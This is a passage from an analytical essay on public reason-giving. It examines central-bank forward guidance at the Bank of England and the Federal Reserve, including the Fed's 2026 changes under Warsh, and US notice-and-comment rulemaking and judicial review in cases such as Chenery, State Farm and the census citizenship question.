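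The pledge had three exceptions, known as knockouts. It would lapse if the MPC expected inflation of 2.5 percent or more in 18 to 24 months' time, if the public's expectations of inflation started to drift, or if the Bank's financial stability committee judged that low rates had become dangerous. The Bank also stressed that 7 percent was a threshold and not a trigger, meaning that the MPC would consider raising rates at that point but would not have to.

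The Bank's pledge was unusually precise for a statement of reasons made in advance, and anyone could look up the unemployment rate. But the forecast failed almost at once. Employment grew much faster than the Bank had expected because output per worker hardly grew, so a modest recovery created many jobs. Official figures in April 2014 showed unemployment at 6.9 percent, eight months after the pledge and more than two years ahead of the forecast.

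By then the Bank had already replaced the threshold. In February 2014 it adopted a looser description of how much spare capacity the economy had, and said that rates would rise only gradually. Rates did not rise until November 2017, when unemployment was 4.3 percent.

The Bank kept its word and never raised rates while unemployment was above 7 percent. Yet a household that had used the threshold to guess when its mortgage would become more expensive would have been wrong by more than three years. The Bank had chosen a number that the public could check, but it turned out to be a poor guide to the pressure on wages and prices that the MPC cared about.

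### The Federal Reserve's promise of 2020

The Federal Reserve made a more Odyssean promise during the pandemic. In August 2020 it announced that, after long periods of inflation below 2 percent, it would aim for inflation moderately above 2 percent for some time. On September 16, with its rate near zero, the FOMC said that it expected to leave the rate there until the economy had reached maximum employment and inflation had risen to 2 percent and was on track to exceed it moderately for some time. Two members dissented. In December the committee added a similar condition for ending its bond purchases of $120 billion a month.

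The median FOMC participant expected 2021 inflation to be 1.8 percent. Inflation reached about 6 percent by the end of that year and about 7 percent in June 2022. The Federal Reserve first raised its rate on March 16, 2022, roughly a year after inflation had passed 2 percent.

Two features of the guidance help explain the delay. First, the conditions on employment and inflation both had to hold, and in the summer of 2021 unemployment was still above 5 percent, although inflation was far above target. Second, the committee had told markets that it would wind down its bond purchases before raising rates. It did not start until November 2021 and took four months to finish.

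*An Early Retrospective on Monetary Policy in the Powell Era* (Romer and Romer, 2026) treats the episode as evidence that guidance can keep a central bank from reacting quickly when conditions change. American Banker's *Powell lookback favors large Fed balance sheet, limited guidance* summarizes the paper as finding that guidance constrained the Federal Reserve.

They are probably right about the delay, but guidance can't have caused most of the inflation. Many officials and private economists thought the price rises would fade on their own. The Bank of England began raising rates only three months earlier, in December 2021, and British inflation still went above 10 percent.

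The case casts some doubt on whether giving reasons in advance will discipline an agency. The Federal Reserve did roughly what it had said it would do, and an outsider comparing its conduct with its guidance would have found little to object to until late 2021. Such a comparison can show whether officials are consistent but not whether their plan was sensible, and a committee that wants to look consistent may stick to a bad plan for longer.

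### Explanation, revision and sanction

Central bankers explained themselves after both failures. Carney had to defend his guidance to the House of Commons Treasury Committee, where in June 2014 the Labour MP Pat McFadden compared the Bank to an "unreliable boyfriend". Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, admitted in June 2022 that central bankers had learned from the inflation how little they understood about it.

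The two central banks revised their stated policies at very different speeds. The Bank of England replaced its threshold within about six months. The Federal Reserve began raising rates quickly in 2022, but it left its 2020 strategy formally in place until its scheduled review in August 2025. By then, Powell said, the idea of an intentional, moderate overshoot "had proved irrelevant".

Neither failure brought much of a penalty. President Biden nominated Powell for a second term in November 2021, and the Senate confirmed him by 80 votes to 19 in May 2022, when consumer prices were rising by more than 8 percent a year. Powell lost the chair in 2026, but hardly as punishment for raising rates too late. According to Hindustan Times' *Kevin Warsh Wanted a ‘Good Family Fight’ at the Fed*, the president who gave his successor the job was more eager for rate cuts than any other in modern memory.

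Both central banks were still accountable in Bovens's sense. But senators had to weigh Powell's handling of the pandemic, his independence and the likely alternatives in a single yes-or-no vote. A single broken forecast, or a promise kept for too long, is unlikely to have decided the outcome.

### The reversal of 2026

Kevin Warsh, whose 2014 review shaped the Bank of England's rules on transcripts, became chair of the Federal Reserve in May 2026. At his first meeting, on June 16 and 17, the FOMC left its rate unchanged and shortened its post-meeting statement from 341 words to 132. The statement's only remark about the future is a promise to deliver price stability (Federal Reserve, 2026). Rugaber (2026) reported in *Federal Reserve keeps rate unchanged* that officials had removed wording that suggested their next move would be a rate cut.

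According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference* (2026), Warsh told reporters that members had agreed to drop forward guidance for different reasons. Some thought it unsuitable at that moment, and others thought the committee should not give it at all. Four times a year, FOMC participants submit forecasts of the economy and of the interest rate they consider appropriate, and the Federal Reserve plots the rates as anonymous dots. Warsh said he had withheld his own projection because submitting a dot did not help him conduct policy.

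The other 18 participants still submitted their rate projections. Nine projected a rate increase by the end of the year, and one reporter remarked that markets had taken the dots as forward guidance. The Federal Reserve had dropped guidance from its statement but was still publishing something very similar, without the views of its most influential participant.

Warsh also announced five task forces, including one on communications. He expected its review to cover the projections, press conferences, meetings, minutes and transcripts, which include the records that Congress pressed for in 1993. *Academics and CEOs dominate Fed advisory boards* (Halaschak, 2026) reports that the task forces' members include academics and chief executives. Federal Reserve staff support the task forces, but the FOMC still makes any decision.

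Some colleagues were sceptical from the start. Hindustan Times describes a dinner on June 16 at which Governor Christopher Waller asked what the point was. Waller said he could predict what the panels would recommend if Warsh told him who would sit on them. Others were interested in the questions but doubted that the schedule left enough time for a committee of 19 to agree.

The committee also became divided. The June decision was unanimous, but in July three of the 12 voters dissented from holding rates steady. In September the FOMC raised its rate by a quarter point, to between 3.75 and 4 percent, its first increase since 2023. When it paused in October, two members voted for another rise, according to *Fed unter Warsh* (2026), an article on a German investors' website. These dissents, on a committee that traditionally discourages them, gave outsiders some of the information that the statement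 no longer contained.

On October 28, Warsh announced that one of the eight meetings in 2027 and two in 2028 would deal only with long-term strategy, with no vote on rates and no policy statement expected. Four meetings a year would satisfy the law, but the Federal Reserve has held eight since 1981, according to Asianet Newsable's *Kevin Warsh Reportedly Explores Cutting Frequency Of Fed Policy Meetings* (2026). Warsh had also shortened the question period at press conferences from about 45 minutes to about 30, according to 김's report for the South Korean news agency Newspim, *미 연준, 2027년 금리 결정 7번만…10월 회의는 '전략 토론'*. The 2027 calendar, which the Federal Reserve published on November 12, no longer has the asterisks that marked meetings with projections.

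The Federal Reserve publishes Chair Kevin Warsh's monthly calendar of scheduled meetings, but it omitted earlier calls with President Trump, which became known only because Trump mentioned them. This is a change from Powell, who disclosed several of his meetings with Trump and described what they discussed. The Straits Times' *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him* (2026) reports another call on December 3, less than a week before a meeting at which most observers expected a rate rise.

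At the start of December, the communications review was still due by the end of the year. Warsh had promised press conferences after each meeting through at least 2026 (Kitco News, *Market participants are learning to play the ball, not the referee*, 2026) but had not said whether they would continue. The other task forces had not finished either. The productivity task force held a conference to gather evidence on November 16, and Richter was still waiting for the balance-sheet recommendations on November 28 (*The Fed's Balance Sheet under Burns, Miller, Volcker, Greenspan*, 2026).

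### Whether markets echo the central bank

Warsh set out his case in a speech at Jackson Hole in August, *In Our Time* (2026), which described a "hall-of-mirrors problem". The Federal Reserve learns about the economy partly from market prices, which combine the judgements of many investors. But guidance encourages those investors to study the Federal Reserve instead of the economy. Prices then reflect what officials have already said, and officials may mistake this for independent confirmation that they were right. Officials and investors can then both miss a change in the economy. Warsh added that people without financial assets would suffer most from the resulting mistakes.

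Warsh cites some evidence for this. *Anchored to the Dot Plot* (Engstrom, 2026) suggests that surveys and market prices move away from the Federal Reserve's old projections too slowly, which makes their errors predictable. Investors seem to rely on these projections more than they should.

He also cites a theoretical paper, *Social Value of Public Information*, by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin (2002). In their model, people want to be right about the economy and also to match what everyone else does. Because everybody hears a public announcement, they give it more weight than its accuracy justifies, and a somewhat more accurate announcement can leave them worse off.

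Lars Svensson (2006) replied in a comment under the same title that this happens only under rather odd conditions. In the model, improving public information does harm only if it is less than one-eighth as precise as what each person already knows privately. The Federal Reserve has hundreds of economists, so it is hard to believe its information is that much worse than a typical trader's. Svensson's reply doesn't settle the matter, though, because Warsh also worries about what the Federal Reserve can learn from prices.

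Yields on government bonds rose between the Federal Reserve's June and July meetings by one of the larger amounts in two decades, although it had not changed its rate. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), Warsh says that reduced guidance may have contributed, and he welcomes the change because he sees investors reacting to economic data. But yields could also have moved more because investors were less sure what the Federal Reserve would do. Evidence that market prices had become better at predicting inflation would support Warsh's interpretation, but a few months of data cannot provide it.

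Woodford made the opposing case in *Central Bank Communication and Policy Effectiveness* (2005), arguing that the overnight rate matters little in itself. Monetary policy works mainly through the overnight rates people expect later, which influence long-term rates, so a central bank that leaves people unsure about future rates gives up some of its control.

Several former officials made practical versions of this argument in comments to The New York Times, which Kelty relays in *Silence by Trump's Fed chief risks rattling markets*. William English, a former director of the Federal Reserve's monetary affairs division, said that communication matters more when meetings are further apart, because a committee that meets often can soon show what it thinks by acting. Donald Kohn, a former vice chair, argued that clearer signals could help the Federal Reserve avoid abrupt moves and emergency meetings,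 since markets cannot adjust in advance to worries that officials never voice.

Going without forward guidance would probably do noticeable but not enormous harm. AP's *Warsh's gamble* (2026) quotes a strategist, George Pearkes, who thinks mortgage rates might be a quarter of a point higher without it. The article also notes that the Dow Jones index fell 2.4 percent on February 4, 1994, when the Federal Reserve announced its first rate rise in five years.

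Much of this dispute concerns forecasts of the interest rate itself rather than reaction functions. If the Federal Reserve said how it would respond to higher inflation, without predicting inflation, investors would still have to study the economy to predict rates, so their prices would still contain new information.

Warsh rejects this option as well. At Jackson Hole he said that economists don't understand the economy well enough to rely on something like a Taylor rule, and that the factors that matter most change over time. The British threshold partly supports his view. The Cato Institute's *Marc Andreessen’s Comments Make the Case for a Rules-Based Fed* draws the opposite conclusion from similar doubts. It notes that the Federal Reserve saw no chance of raising rates in 2026 and later raised them, and argues that officials who forecast so badly should have less discretion.

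Warsh's objection works against a fixed formula, but less well against naming the considerations that would lead to a decision. He named some himself in the same speech, saying that the committee must be confident that underlying inflation was moving towards 2 percent clearly and fast enough, that otherwise it had work to do, and that recent progress had been modest. This gave outsiders a reaction function in words, which they could compare with the FOMC's decision to raise rates at its next meeting. But he gave no figures for "clearly" or "fast enough", so he could probably have defended a decision to wait just as easily. After the October meeting, Mint's *Warsh is changing the Fed. Its inflation problem remains* found little clarity about what would persuade the committee to raise rates again.

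### What citizens are owed

Mena quotes several reasons Ben Bernanke gave when he held the Federal Reserve's first formal press conference in 2011: to help the public understand the Federal Reserve's actions, to help the markets understand them, and to be accountable to the public. A central bank can do one of these without the others, though people often treat them as the same.

Traders want to know the Federal Reserve's next move because they can profit from it, but most citizens have little use for a plot of 18 anonymous forecasts. They have a stronger claim to know what the Federal Reserve has done with its power and why, which it can explain without making predictions. At the June press conference, Brian Cheung of NBC News asked Warsh how he would explain himself to someone in a grocery store. Warsh explained the job clearly without giving any forward guidance. He said that the Federal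 Reserve could do little about the price of oil or eggs, but that its job was to stop increases in those prices from spreading through the economy.

Warsh was less forthcoming about the decision itself. Claire Jones of the Financial Times asked why the committee had not raised rates, given what it had just written about inflation. He replied that he had nothing to add to the statement, which gave no reason for the decision. Jones was asking about a choice the committee had made that day, which an official can explain without predicting the next one.

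The reasons eventually appear in the minutes, and in August Warsh told his audience that most members had preferred in July to wait for more information. But minutes don't give reporters a chance to ask questions, and they appear only a few weeks before the next decision.

Warsh would rather be judged on outcomes. He ended his list of principles at Jackson Hole by saying that the only true test of the Federal Reserve's credibility was whether it delivered on its remit, and he quoted the test pilot Chuck Yeager: "At the moment of truth, there are either reasons or results." He also accepted that the central bank was responsible for 65 months of high inflation.

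People care about results, but Congress needs the reasons for decisions to tell bad judgement from bad luck, especially because interest rates affect prices only after a long and uncertain delay. Warsh gave no date by which inflation should be back at 2 percent, so it is unclear when anyone could say he had failed.

The planned strategy meetings may therefore matter more to citizens than the missing guidance. An argument about which goals to put first, or how long to tolerate inflation above the target, is much easier for legislators to follow than a forecast of next quarter's interest rate. When reporters asked Warsh in October what the Federal Reserve would disclose from these meetings, he answered that it was "not obvious", according to The Standard's *Fed's Warsh announces changes in how future FOMC meetings will go*.

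## Notice-and-comment: rules that fall if their reasons fail

When Warsh told a reporter that he had nothing to add to the committee's statement, she had no way to make him say more. If a US regulator gave so little explanation for a new rule, a court would probably strike the rule down.

The difference comes from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. Under its notice-and-comment procedure, an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and explains the final rule. People harmed by the rule can then challenge it in court. The court can set the rule aside if the explanation is inadequate, even when the agency had the power to make the rule. Agencies issue the vast majority of their rules this way (Garvey, 2017, *A Brief Overview of Rulemaking and Judicial Review*).

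### The procedure, step by step

The APA's own instructions are short, and courts have added much of the detail.

| Step | What the agency must produce | What a challenger can attack |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A notice giving its legal authority and the rule's terms or subject | A final rule that nobody could have seen coming |
| Data | The main studies behind the proposal | Evidence that the agency relied on but kept back |
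| Comments | A chance for anyone to send views, data or arguments | Too little time or information to comment usefully |
| Response | Answers to significant comments | Silence about a serious objection |
| Final rule | A statement of the rule's basis and purpose | Reasons that do not fit the evidence or the statute |
| Court review | The record of everything above | Any of these faults, or a lack of legal authority |

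The notice appears in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Congress amended the procedure in 2023, and the U.S. Code's *Rule making* (2023) now requires a plain-language summary of the proposal in no more than 100 words. The procedure does not require agencies to write anything else for readers without specialist knowledge, and agencies can give their reasons for the final rule in technical language.

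The final rule can differ from the proposal, since commenting would otherwise be pointless. But a Department of Transportation (2024) memo explains that the final rule must be a "logical outgrowth" of the notice, meaning that interested people should have anticipated the change. In 1985, for example, a federal appeals court rejected a rule that removed chocolate milk from a nutrition programme for mothers and young children. The proposal had discussed sugar in cereal and juice but did not indicate that flavoured milk might be removed, so the chocolate makers had not defended it.

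This protects people from surprises, but it also gives agencies a reason to settle the important questions before they publish anything. An agency that learns something unexpected from the comments may have to start again with a new proposal.

Courts inferred from the APA a duty for agencies to disclose their data, though its text does not state one. The most famous example is the Second Circuit's decision in *United States of America v. Nova Scotia Food Products Corp* (1977). After several cases of botulism from smoked fish, the Food and Drug Administration required processors to heat the fish to 180 degrees Fahrenheit for at least 30 minutes. A company that smoked whitefish objected that so much heat would make its product unsaleable. The court refused to enforce the rule against the company because the agency had not disclosed the science behind the rule or answered the objection.

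The disclosure duty has a weak legal basis. In a 1978 case about the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant, the Supreme Court held that judges may not add procedures to the ones the APA prescribes. According to *Administrative Procedure Act*, a guide from ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, the ruling largely ended the practice. Lower courts still insist on disclosure, but Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, argued in 2008 that the duty has little support in the statute. If the Supreme Court agreed with him, outside experts would lose a great deal, because they cannot check a study that the agency keeps to itself.

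Agencies don't count comments as votes, and they have to answer only the significant ones, which are roughly those that would require a change to the rule if they were true. The agency then issues what the APA calls a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. For a major rule, this statement can run to hundreds of pages, because somebody may sue over any point the agency leaves out. Judicial review has thus made the reasons more complete but much harder for an ordinary citizen to read.

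### Reasons given at the time

A court judges an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The principle comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). While the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganise a utility company, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares. The SEC found no fraud and accepted that the managers had paid a fair price, but it refused to let them convert the shares into stock of the new company, as other shareholders could, because it believed that courts had long forbidden managers to make such purchases.

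The Supreme Court found no such prohibition in the earlier cases. In court, the SEC argued instead that its experience with reorganisations justified a strict rule. The justices accepted that Congress might have given it the power to adopt one. But the SEC had not relied on that power in its order, and a court could not make the policy judgement for it.

When the case went back, the SEC ruled against the managers again, this time citing its own experience. The Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1947, so after four more years of litigation the managers had gained only a better explanation.

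Courts are stricter about an agency's stated reasons than about those of Congress or a lower court. Stack (2007) points out that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds Congress never stated, and that appeals courts can uphold a lower court's judgment despite its bad reasoning. One justification for the difference is that Congress delegated the decision to the agency's officials, not to the lawyers who later defend it. If the lawyers could supply new reasons, the officials would have little need to find good ones before acting.

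### How judges found the hole in a car-safety decision

The best-known test of an agency's reasoning comes from the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). The case concerned "passive restraints", which protect people in a crash without their having to do anything. The two types were airbags and automatic seatbelts, which were attached to the door and closed around the passenger.

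Congress had told the Department of Transportation to set safety standards for cars. In 1967 the department required cars to have ordinary seatbelts, but too few people wore them. Over about 60 rulemaking notices, it imposed, amended, withdrew and reimposed a requirement for passive restraints. The 1977 version let manufacturers choose between airbags and automatic belts. The department's responsible agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year.

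In 1981, under a new president, NHTSA withdrew the requirement before it had taken effect. Its argument went roughly like this:

1. In 1977 NHTSA had expected airbags in 60 percent of new cars and automatic belts in the rest, but manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent.
2. Drivers could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached.
3. NHTSA therefore could not reliably predict that belt use would rise by even 5 percentage points.
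4. The requirement would cost about $1 billion, which was unreasonable without more confidence in the benefits.
5. NHTSA would therefore withdraw the whole requirement.

A reader can see that the conclusion goes too far without knowing how an airbag works. The problem NHTSA described was with detachable belts. If they would not protect people, the obvious response was to stop accepting them and require airbags. In its 1981 analysis, NHTSA said it had no basis for revising its earlier finding that airbags were effective. Yet its explanation for withdrawing the requirement did not contain a single sentence about requiring airbags alone.

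In the Supreme Court, the car manufacturers offered reasons for rejecting that option, including the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars and the risk of a public backlash. Applying the Chenery principle, the Court refused to consider these reasons because NHTSA had not given them itself. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had to explain why it had not required airbags.

The question of automatic belts was harder. Surveys had found that drivers with automatic belts used their belts more than twice as often as drivers with manual ones. NHTSA doubted that the finding would hold for the whole country, because the surveyed drivers had chosen to buy these cars and the cars would not start unless the belt was connected. The Court left that judgement to the agency, since deciding how far a field study applies is a matter for experts.

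But five justices thought NHTSA had overlooked that people have to remember to fasten a manual belt on every trip, while an automatic belt keeps working once someone has reattached it. NHTSA's own studies had identified laziness as an important reason for low belt use, but with automatic belts laziness would help keep people belted. Between 20 and 50 percent of motorists wore belts at least sometimes, and they seemed likely to wear automatic ones more often. The Court did not decide whether they would, but told NHTSA to consider the question.

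NHTSA had also dismissed belts that could not be detached but let out enough slack for the wearer to climb free. It assumed that the public would hate them as it had hated the ignition interlock, which kept a car from starting. But it never explained why a belt that did not interfere with driving would provoke the same anger.

The Court summarised the test in terms that judges still use. An agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". Its action is normally arbitrary and capricious if it:

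- relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider,
- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem,
- gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence, or
- reached a result too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

Judges can apply much of this test by comparing documents. In *State Farm*, they compared the 1981 decision with what NHTSA had said in 1977 and with the options it had already approved. They deferred to NHTSA on the survey data, which they would have needed expertise to assess. Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, argue that agencies owe the same kind of explanation when AI drafts a rule.

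The method worked partly because the case suited it. NHTSA had been writing about passive restraints since 1969, so the judges had many findings to compare. The challengers were insurance companies, which paid for injuries and could afford good lawyers. A more careful agency would have included a few paragraphs on why it rejected airbags, which would have made the challenge much harder to win.

Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four justices who disagreed about detachable belts, thought NHTSA's explanation was "by no means a model" but good enough. He connected the agency's change of view to the election of a president from a different party, and considered that a perfectly reasonable ground for reappraising the costs and benefits of a programme. His argument has force, because voters would have little control over agencies if experts' earlier findings could block every change of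 policy. But the majority allowed NHTSA to change course if it explained why, and in 2009 the Supreme Court made clear that an agency need not prove its new policy better than the old one.

The ruling led Secretary of Transportation Elizabeth Dole to reinstate the passive-restraint requirement in 1984, to be phased in unless states with two-thirds of the population passed seatbelt laws that met her conditions. Too few states did so. In 1991 Congress settled the question NHTSA had failed to discuss by requiring airbags in all new cars.

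### Reasons that officials made up

Under State Farm, courts test whether an agency's stated reasons support its decision, not whether they were the real ones. A decision that officials made on other grounds can therefore survive review if a competent lawyer writes a sound argument for it.

The Supreme Court faced this problem in *Department of Commerce v. New York*. In March 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minorities from having their votes diluted. According to WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*, government experts expected about 6.5 million people to go uncounted because many immigrants would not respond.

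Schwartz and Hayes (2019), in *The Supreme Court Temporarily Blocks Citizenship Question on the 2020 Census*, describe the evidence that undermined Ross's claim that the question was meant to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. Ross began working on the question about a week after taking office, when there was no sign that he was thinking about the Act. His department then went to great lengths to get the Justice Department to ask for the data. Much of this came out only because the trial judge let the challengers obtain evidence outside the agency's official record.

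Chief Justice John Roberts joined the four other conservatives in holding that the evidence could support Ross's decision, but he joined the four liberals in holding that Ross had acted unlawfully by giving a reason that was not his real one. Accepting that reason, Roberts wrote, would turn judicial review into an "empty ritual" (The Texas Tribune, *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold*, 2019). Ross was free to try again with an honest explanation, but the forms had to go to the printer, and the administration dropped the citizenship question.

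Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action as pretextual. In his view, an agency's decision should stand if its stated reasons are adequate, even if the agency had others. Murray (2020), in *Reconceptualizing Pretext's Role in Administrative Law*, likewise argues that the APA does not forbid pretextual explanations. Officials leave out some of their motives for nearly every political decision, and judges looking for them could find a pretext in almost any rule they dislike. But if invented reasons are acceptable, then published reasons reveal little about how officials use their power, which was Mashaw's worry about hearings.

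The ruling is probably easy to avoid. Courts look beyond the official record only after a strong showing of bad faith, and few challengers can make one. It also mattered that Ross gave only one reason. An official who gives four respectable reasons and one false one is much harder to catch, and *Honesty in Reason* (Flesch 2022) includes giving several reasons among the ways an agency might avoid a finding of pretext.

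### Who comments

Anyone can comment on a proposed rule, but most comments come from businesses. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They recorded whether commenters wanted more or less regulation, and whether the final rule moved in that direction. Businesses and their trade associations sent 57 percent of the comments, and public interest groups sent about 6 percent. Agencies tended to move towards what business commenters wanted, and more so when businesses made up a larger share of the commenters. Other commenters had no comparable influence.

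This is a correlation, and it has a fairly innocent explanation. A company that will have to comply with a rule often knows things the agency doesn't, such as what equipment costs or how long it takes to install. An agency that responds to good evidence will respond to whoever has it. But the people who breathe the air near a factory also have interests, and they rarely have engineers to produce technical evidence for them.

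Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters found a larger imbalance in *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), a study of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollutants. Industry submitted about 81 percent of the comments and public interest groups about 4 percent. These groups commented on fewer than half of the rules. More than four in five of the significant changes EPA made after the comments weakened the rule.

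Wagner and her colleagues also counted letters, calls and meetings before EPA published its proposals, and found that industry had about 170 times as many as public interest groups. One would expect this if the logical-outgrowth test pushes agencies to settle matters early. FOMC members were similarly suspected of moving their real discussion into pre-meetings.

The 2017 debate on net neutrality illustrates the opposite problem, in which public participation looks much broader than it is. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others, and it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had generated 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal, many in the names of real people who had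 never agreed to send them. A 19-year-old college student had submitted more than 7.7 million against repeal, using made-up names.

The fakes do not seem to have changed the outcome. The FCC said it had considered the arguments and not the number of people making them, and in 2019 an appeals court upheld most of the repeal. The procedure is supposed to weigh arguments this way, because an agency has to answer a sound objection even if only one person makes it. But real people also sent comments, and many probably thought they were voting. A Stanford researcher, Ryan Singel, examined about 800,000 comments that were not form letters and found that 99.7 percent opposed repeal. At most, these commenters could expect the FCC to answer their best arguments, not to do what most of them wanted.

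### What happens when agencies lose

Agencies usually win when courts review their reasoning. *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (2008), by Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein, examined appeals-court decisions from 1996 to 2006 in which judges tested the reasoning of EPA or the National Labor Relations Board. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents voted to uphold 72 percent of liberal agency decisions and 55 percent of conservative ones. Republican appointees voted to uphold 58 percent of liberal decisions and 72 percent of conservative ones. Both groups applied the State Farm test, which evidently leaves plenty of room for judges' own politics. Still, each group upheld more than half of the decisions it was likely to dislike, so judges were not simply voting for their side.

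An agency that loses in court usually gets another try. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott (1990) found that challengers who won a remand, which sends the case back to the agency, eventually obtained major changes in about 40 percent of cases. William Jordan (2000) studied rules that the federal appeals court in Washington sent back for poor reasoning between 1985 and 1995, and found that the agencies still managed to carry out their policies in about 80 percent of cases. The studies cover different kinds of decisions, so they don't necessarily conflict.

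Agencies lose in court much more often when they hurry. The Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University tracked 246 legal challenges to agency actions under the first Trump administration and found that the government won only about 22 percent. Scholars usually put the normal rate at around 70 percent. The institute opposed many of these policies, and people tend to sue over the weakest ones, but these factors probably don't explain such a large gap.

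Many scholars worry that the threat of judicial review discourages agencies from making rules at all, a problem they call ossification. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Mashaw and David Harfst argued that after a series of defeats in court, NHTSA largely gave up writing new safety standards and instead ordered recalls, which were easier to defend but saved fewer lives.

The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Following the Yellow Brick Road* puts the average rulemaking at about four years, with a range of one to 13. These figures are close to what the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in 2009 for just 16 rules, so they may not describe typical ones. Yackee and Yackee (2010) used a far larger set of rules and found little evidence that procedure generally slowed agencies. Most rules are minor and go through quickly, while a few big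 ones take years. Neither study can count the rules that an agency never attempted because it expected to lose.

### Issuing rules without asking

An agency can also issue some rules without inviting comments. The APA exempts rules on military and foreign affairs, on the government's own property, staff, grants and contracts, and on agencies' internal procedures. It also lets an agency proceed without notice for "good cause", if asking the public would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The Justice Department's 1947 manual on the APA gave the example of an air-crash investigation showing that a new safety rule was needed immediately.

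Agencies often use these exceptions. GAO reported in 2012 that they had issued about 35 percent of major rules and 44 percent of other rules without a proposal between 2003 and 2010, most often citing good cause. Agencies asked for comments after issuing 77 of the major rules in GAO's sample, but never responded in 26 of those cases.

Rules of this last kind, called interim final rules, take effect immediately, and the agency promises to consider comments and publish a final version later. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) cites a count in which agencies had never finalised about 60 percent of the interim rules published since the early 1990s.

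Hart-Curran and Kranz, of Harvard's environmental law programme, list what they consider new uses of the exceptions. The table gives some of their examples and the state of each dispute in mid-June 2026.

| Action | Government's reason for skipping prior comment | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Later deadlines for methane limits at oil and gas sites, July 2025 | The change was small and the old deadlines impracticable | Challenge dismissed as moot after EPA finalised the rule |
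| Delay of emission limits for steel plants, July 2025 | Plants had compliance problems that needed solving first | Argued in May 2026, undecided |
| Repeal of a limit on showerhead flow, April 2025 | The president had ordered it | No challenge |
| Repeal of civil-rights rules on unintentional discrimination, December 2025 | The rules concerned federal grants | No challenge found |
| New limits on immigration appeals, February 2026 | Internal procedure and foreign affairs | Judge struck down the parts that affected outsiders; government appealed |
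| Commercial fishing in an Atlantic marine monument, April 2026 | The president's proclamation left no choice | Undecided |

The administration has a case for at least some of this. When the Department of Health and Human Services ended its policy of inviting comments on exempt rules in March 2025, it argued that duties beyond those in the statute cost money and made it slower to adapt. The policy dated from 1971, and Congress had never required it. President Trump went further in his April 2025 memorandum on unlawful regulations, telling agencies to identify rules that conflicted with recent Supreme Court decisions and repeal them without notice. He argued that comments are unnecessary when the law requires a repeal, and that enforcing an unlawful rule is contrary to the public interest.

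That argument is fairly strong if a court has already struck down the rule, but much weaker if the agency has only inferred from another case that its rule must be unlawful. Officials may be wrong about the law, and even if they are right, they can often amend the rule instead of repealing it. Comments could be useful in both situations. Few agencies had relied on this theory by June 2026, despite pressure from the White House.

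It is also not clear that agencies are skipping comment more often than before. The Union of Concerned Scientists found that the administration skipped notice-and-comment for about 31 percent of its final rules between January 20 and July 31, 2025. That is lower than GAO's figures for 2003 to 2010, although the two counts may not use the same definitions. The kinds of rules that agencies issue this way have changed, and so have the reasons they give. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process* (2025) cites the creation of a new immigration police force as another example. The Department of Energy explained the showerhead repeal only by citing the president's directive, so nobody could test its reasoning under State Farm.

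Judges have mostly resisted when cases reached them. In December 2025 a federal court in Massachusetts threw out a pause on wind energy approvals, holding that the president's order was not a sufficient explanation. The judge in the immigration case noted that the government's view of what counts as foreign affairs would cover almost any immigration rule. But in 2026 an appeals court in Washington excused an agency that had barely explained its change of position, because the court agreed that the law left the agency no choice.

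EPA has also asked courts to strike down its own rules. One such request, concerning the 2024 soot limit, was still pending when Hart-Curran and Kranz wrote, but the Associated Press reported in June 2026 that the judges had refused it. If they had agreed, the limit would have been removed without a proposal or public comments. In 2022, Roberts and three other justices criticised the Biden administration for a similar move, accepting an adverse court ruling instead of appealing.

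Agencies can get much of what they want from a rule even if a court might later rule against them. EPA's interim rule on methane gave oil and gas companies more time to comply as soon as it took effect. Environmental groups sued, but the companies kept the extension while the case was pending. In December EPA issued the final version, and the court dismissed the case without deciding whether EPA should have taken public comment before issuing the interim rule.

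EPA's treatment of coke ovens, which make fuel for steel mills, shows how an administration can try to put a decision beyond judicial review. In July 2025 EPA delayed new emission limits without first taking public comment, calling the deadlines infeasible. In October it reversed itself, saying it did not expect companies to have significant immediate problems complying. The next month President Trump exempted every coke oven from the limits for two years, on the ground that the technology needed to meet them was unproven. He used a national-security clause in the Clean Air Act that no earlier president had invoked. The government has told the court hearing the challenge that his decision is essentially unreviewable.

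## Regulatory impact statements: putting costs and benefits on the record

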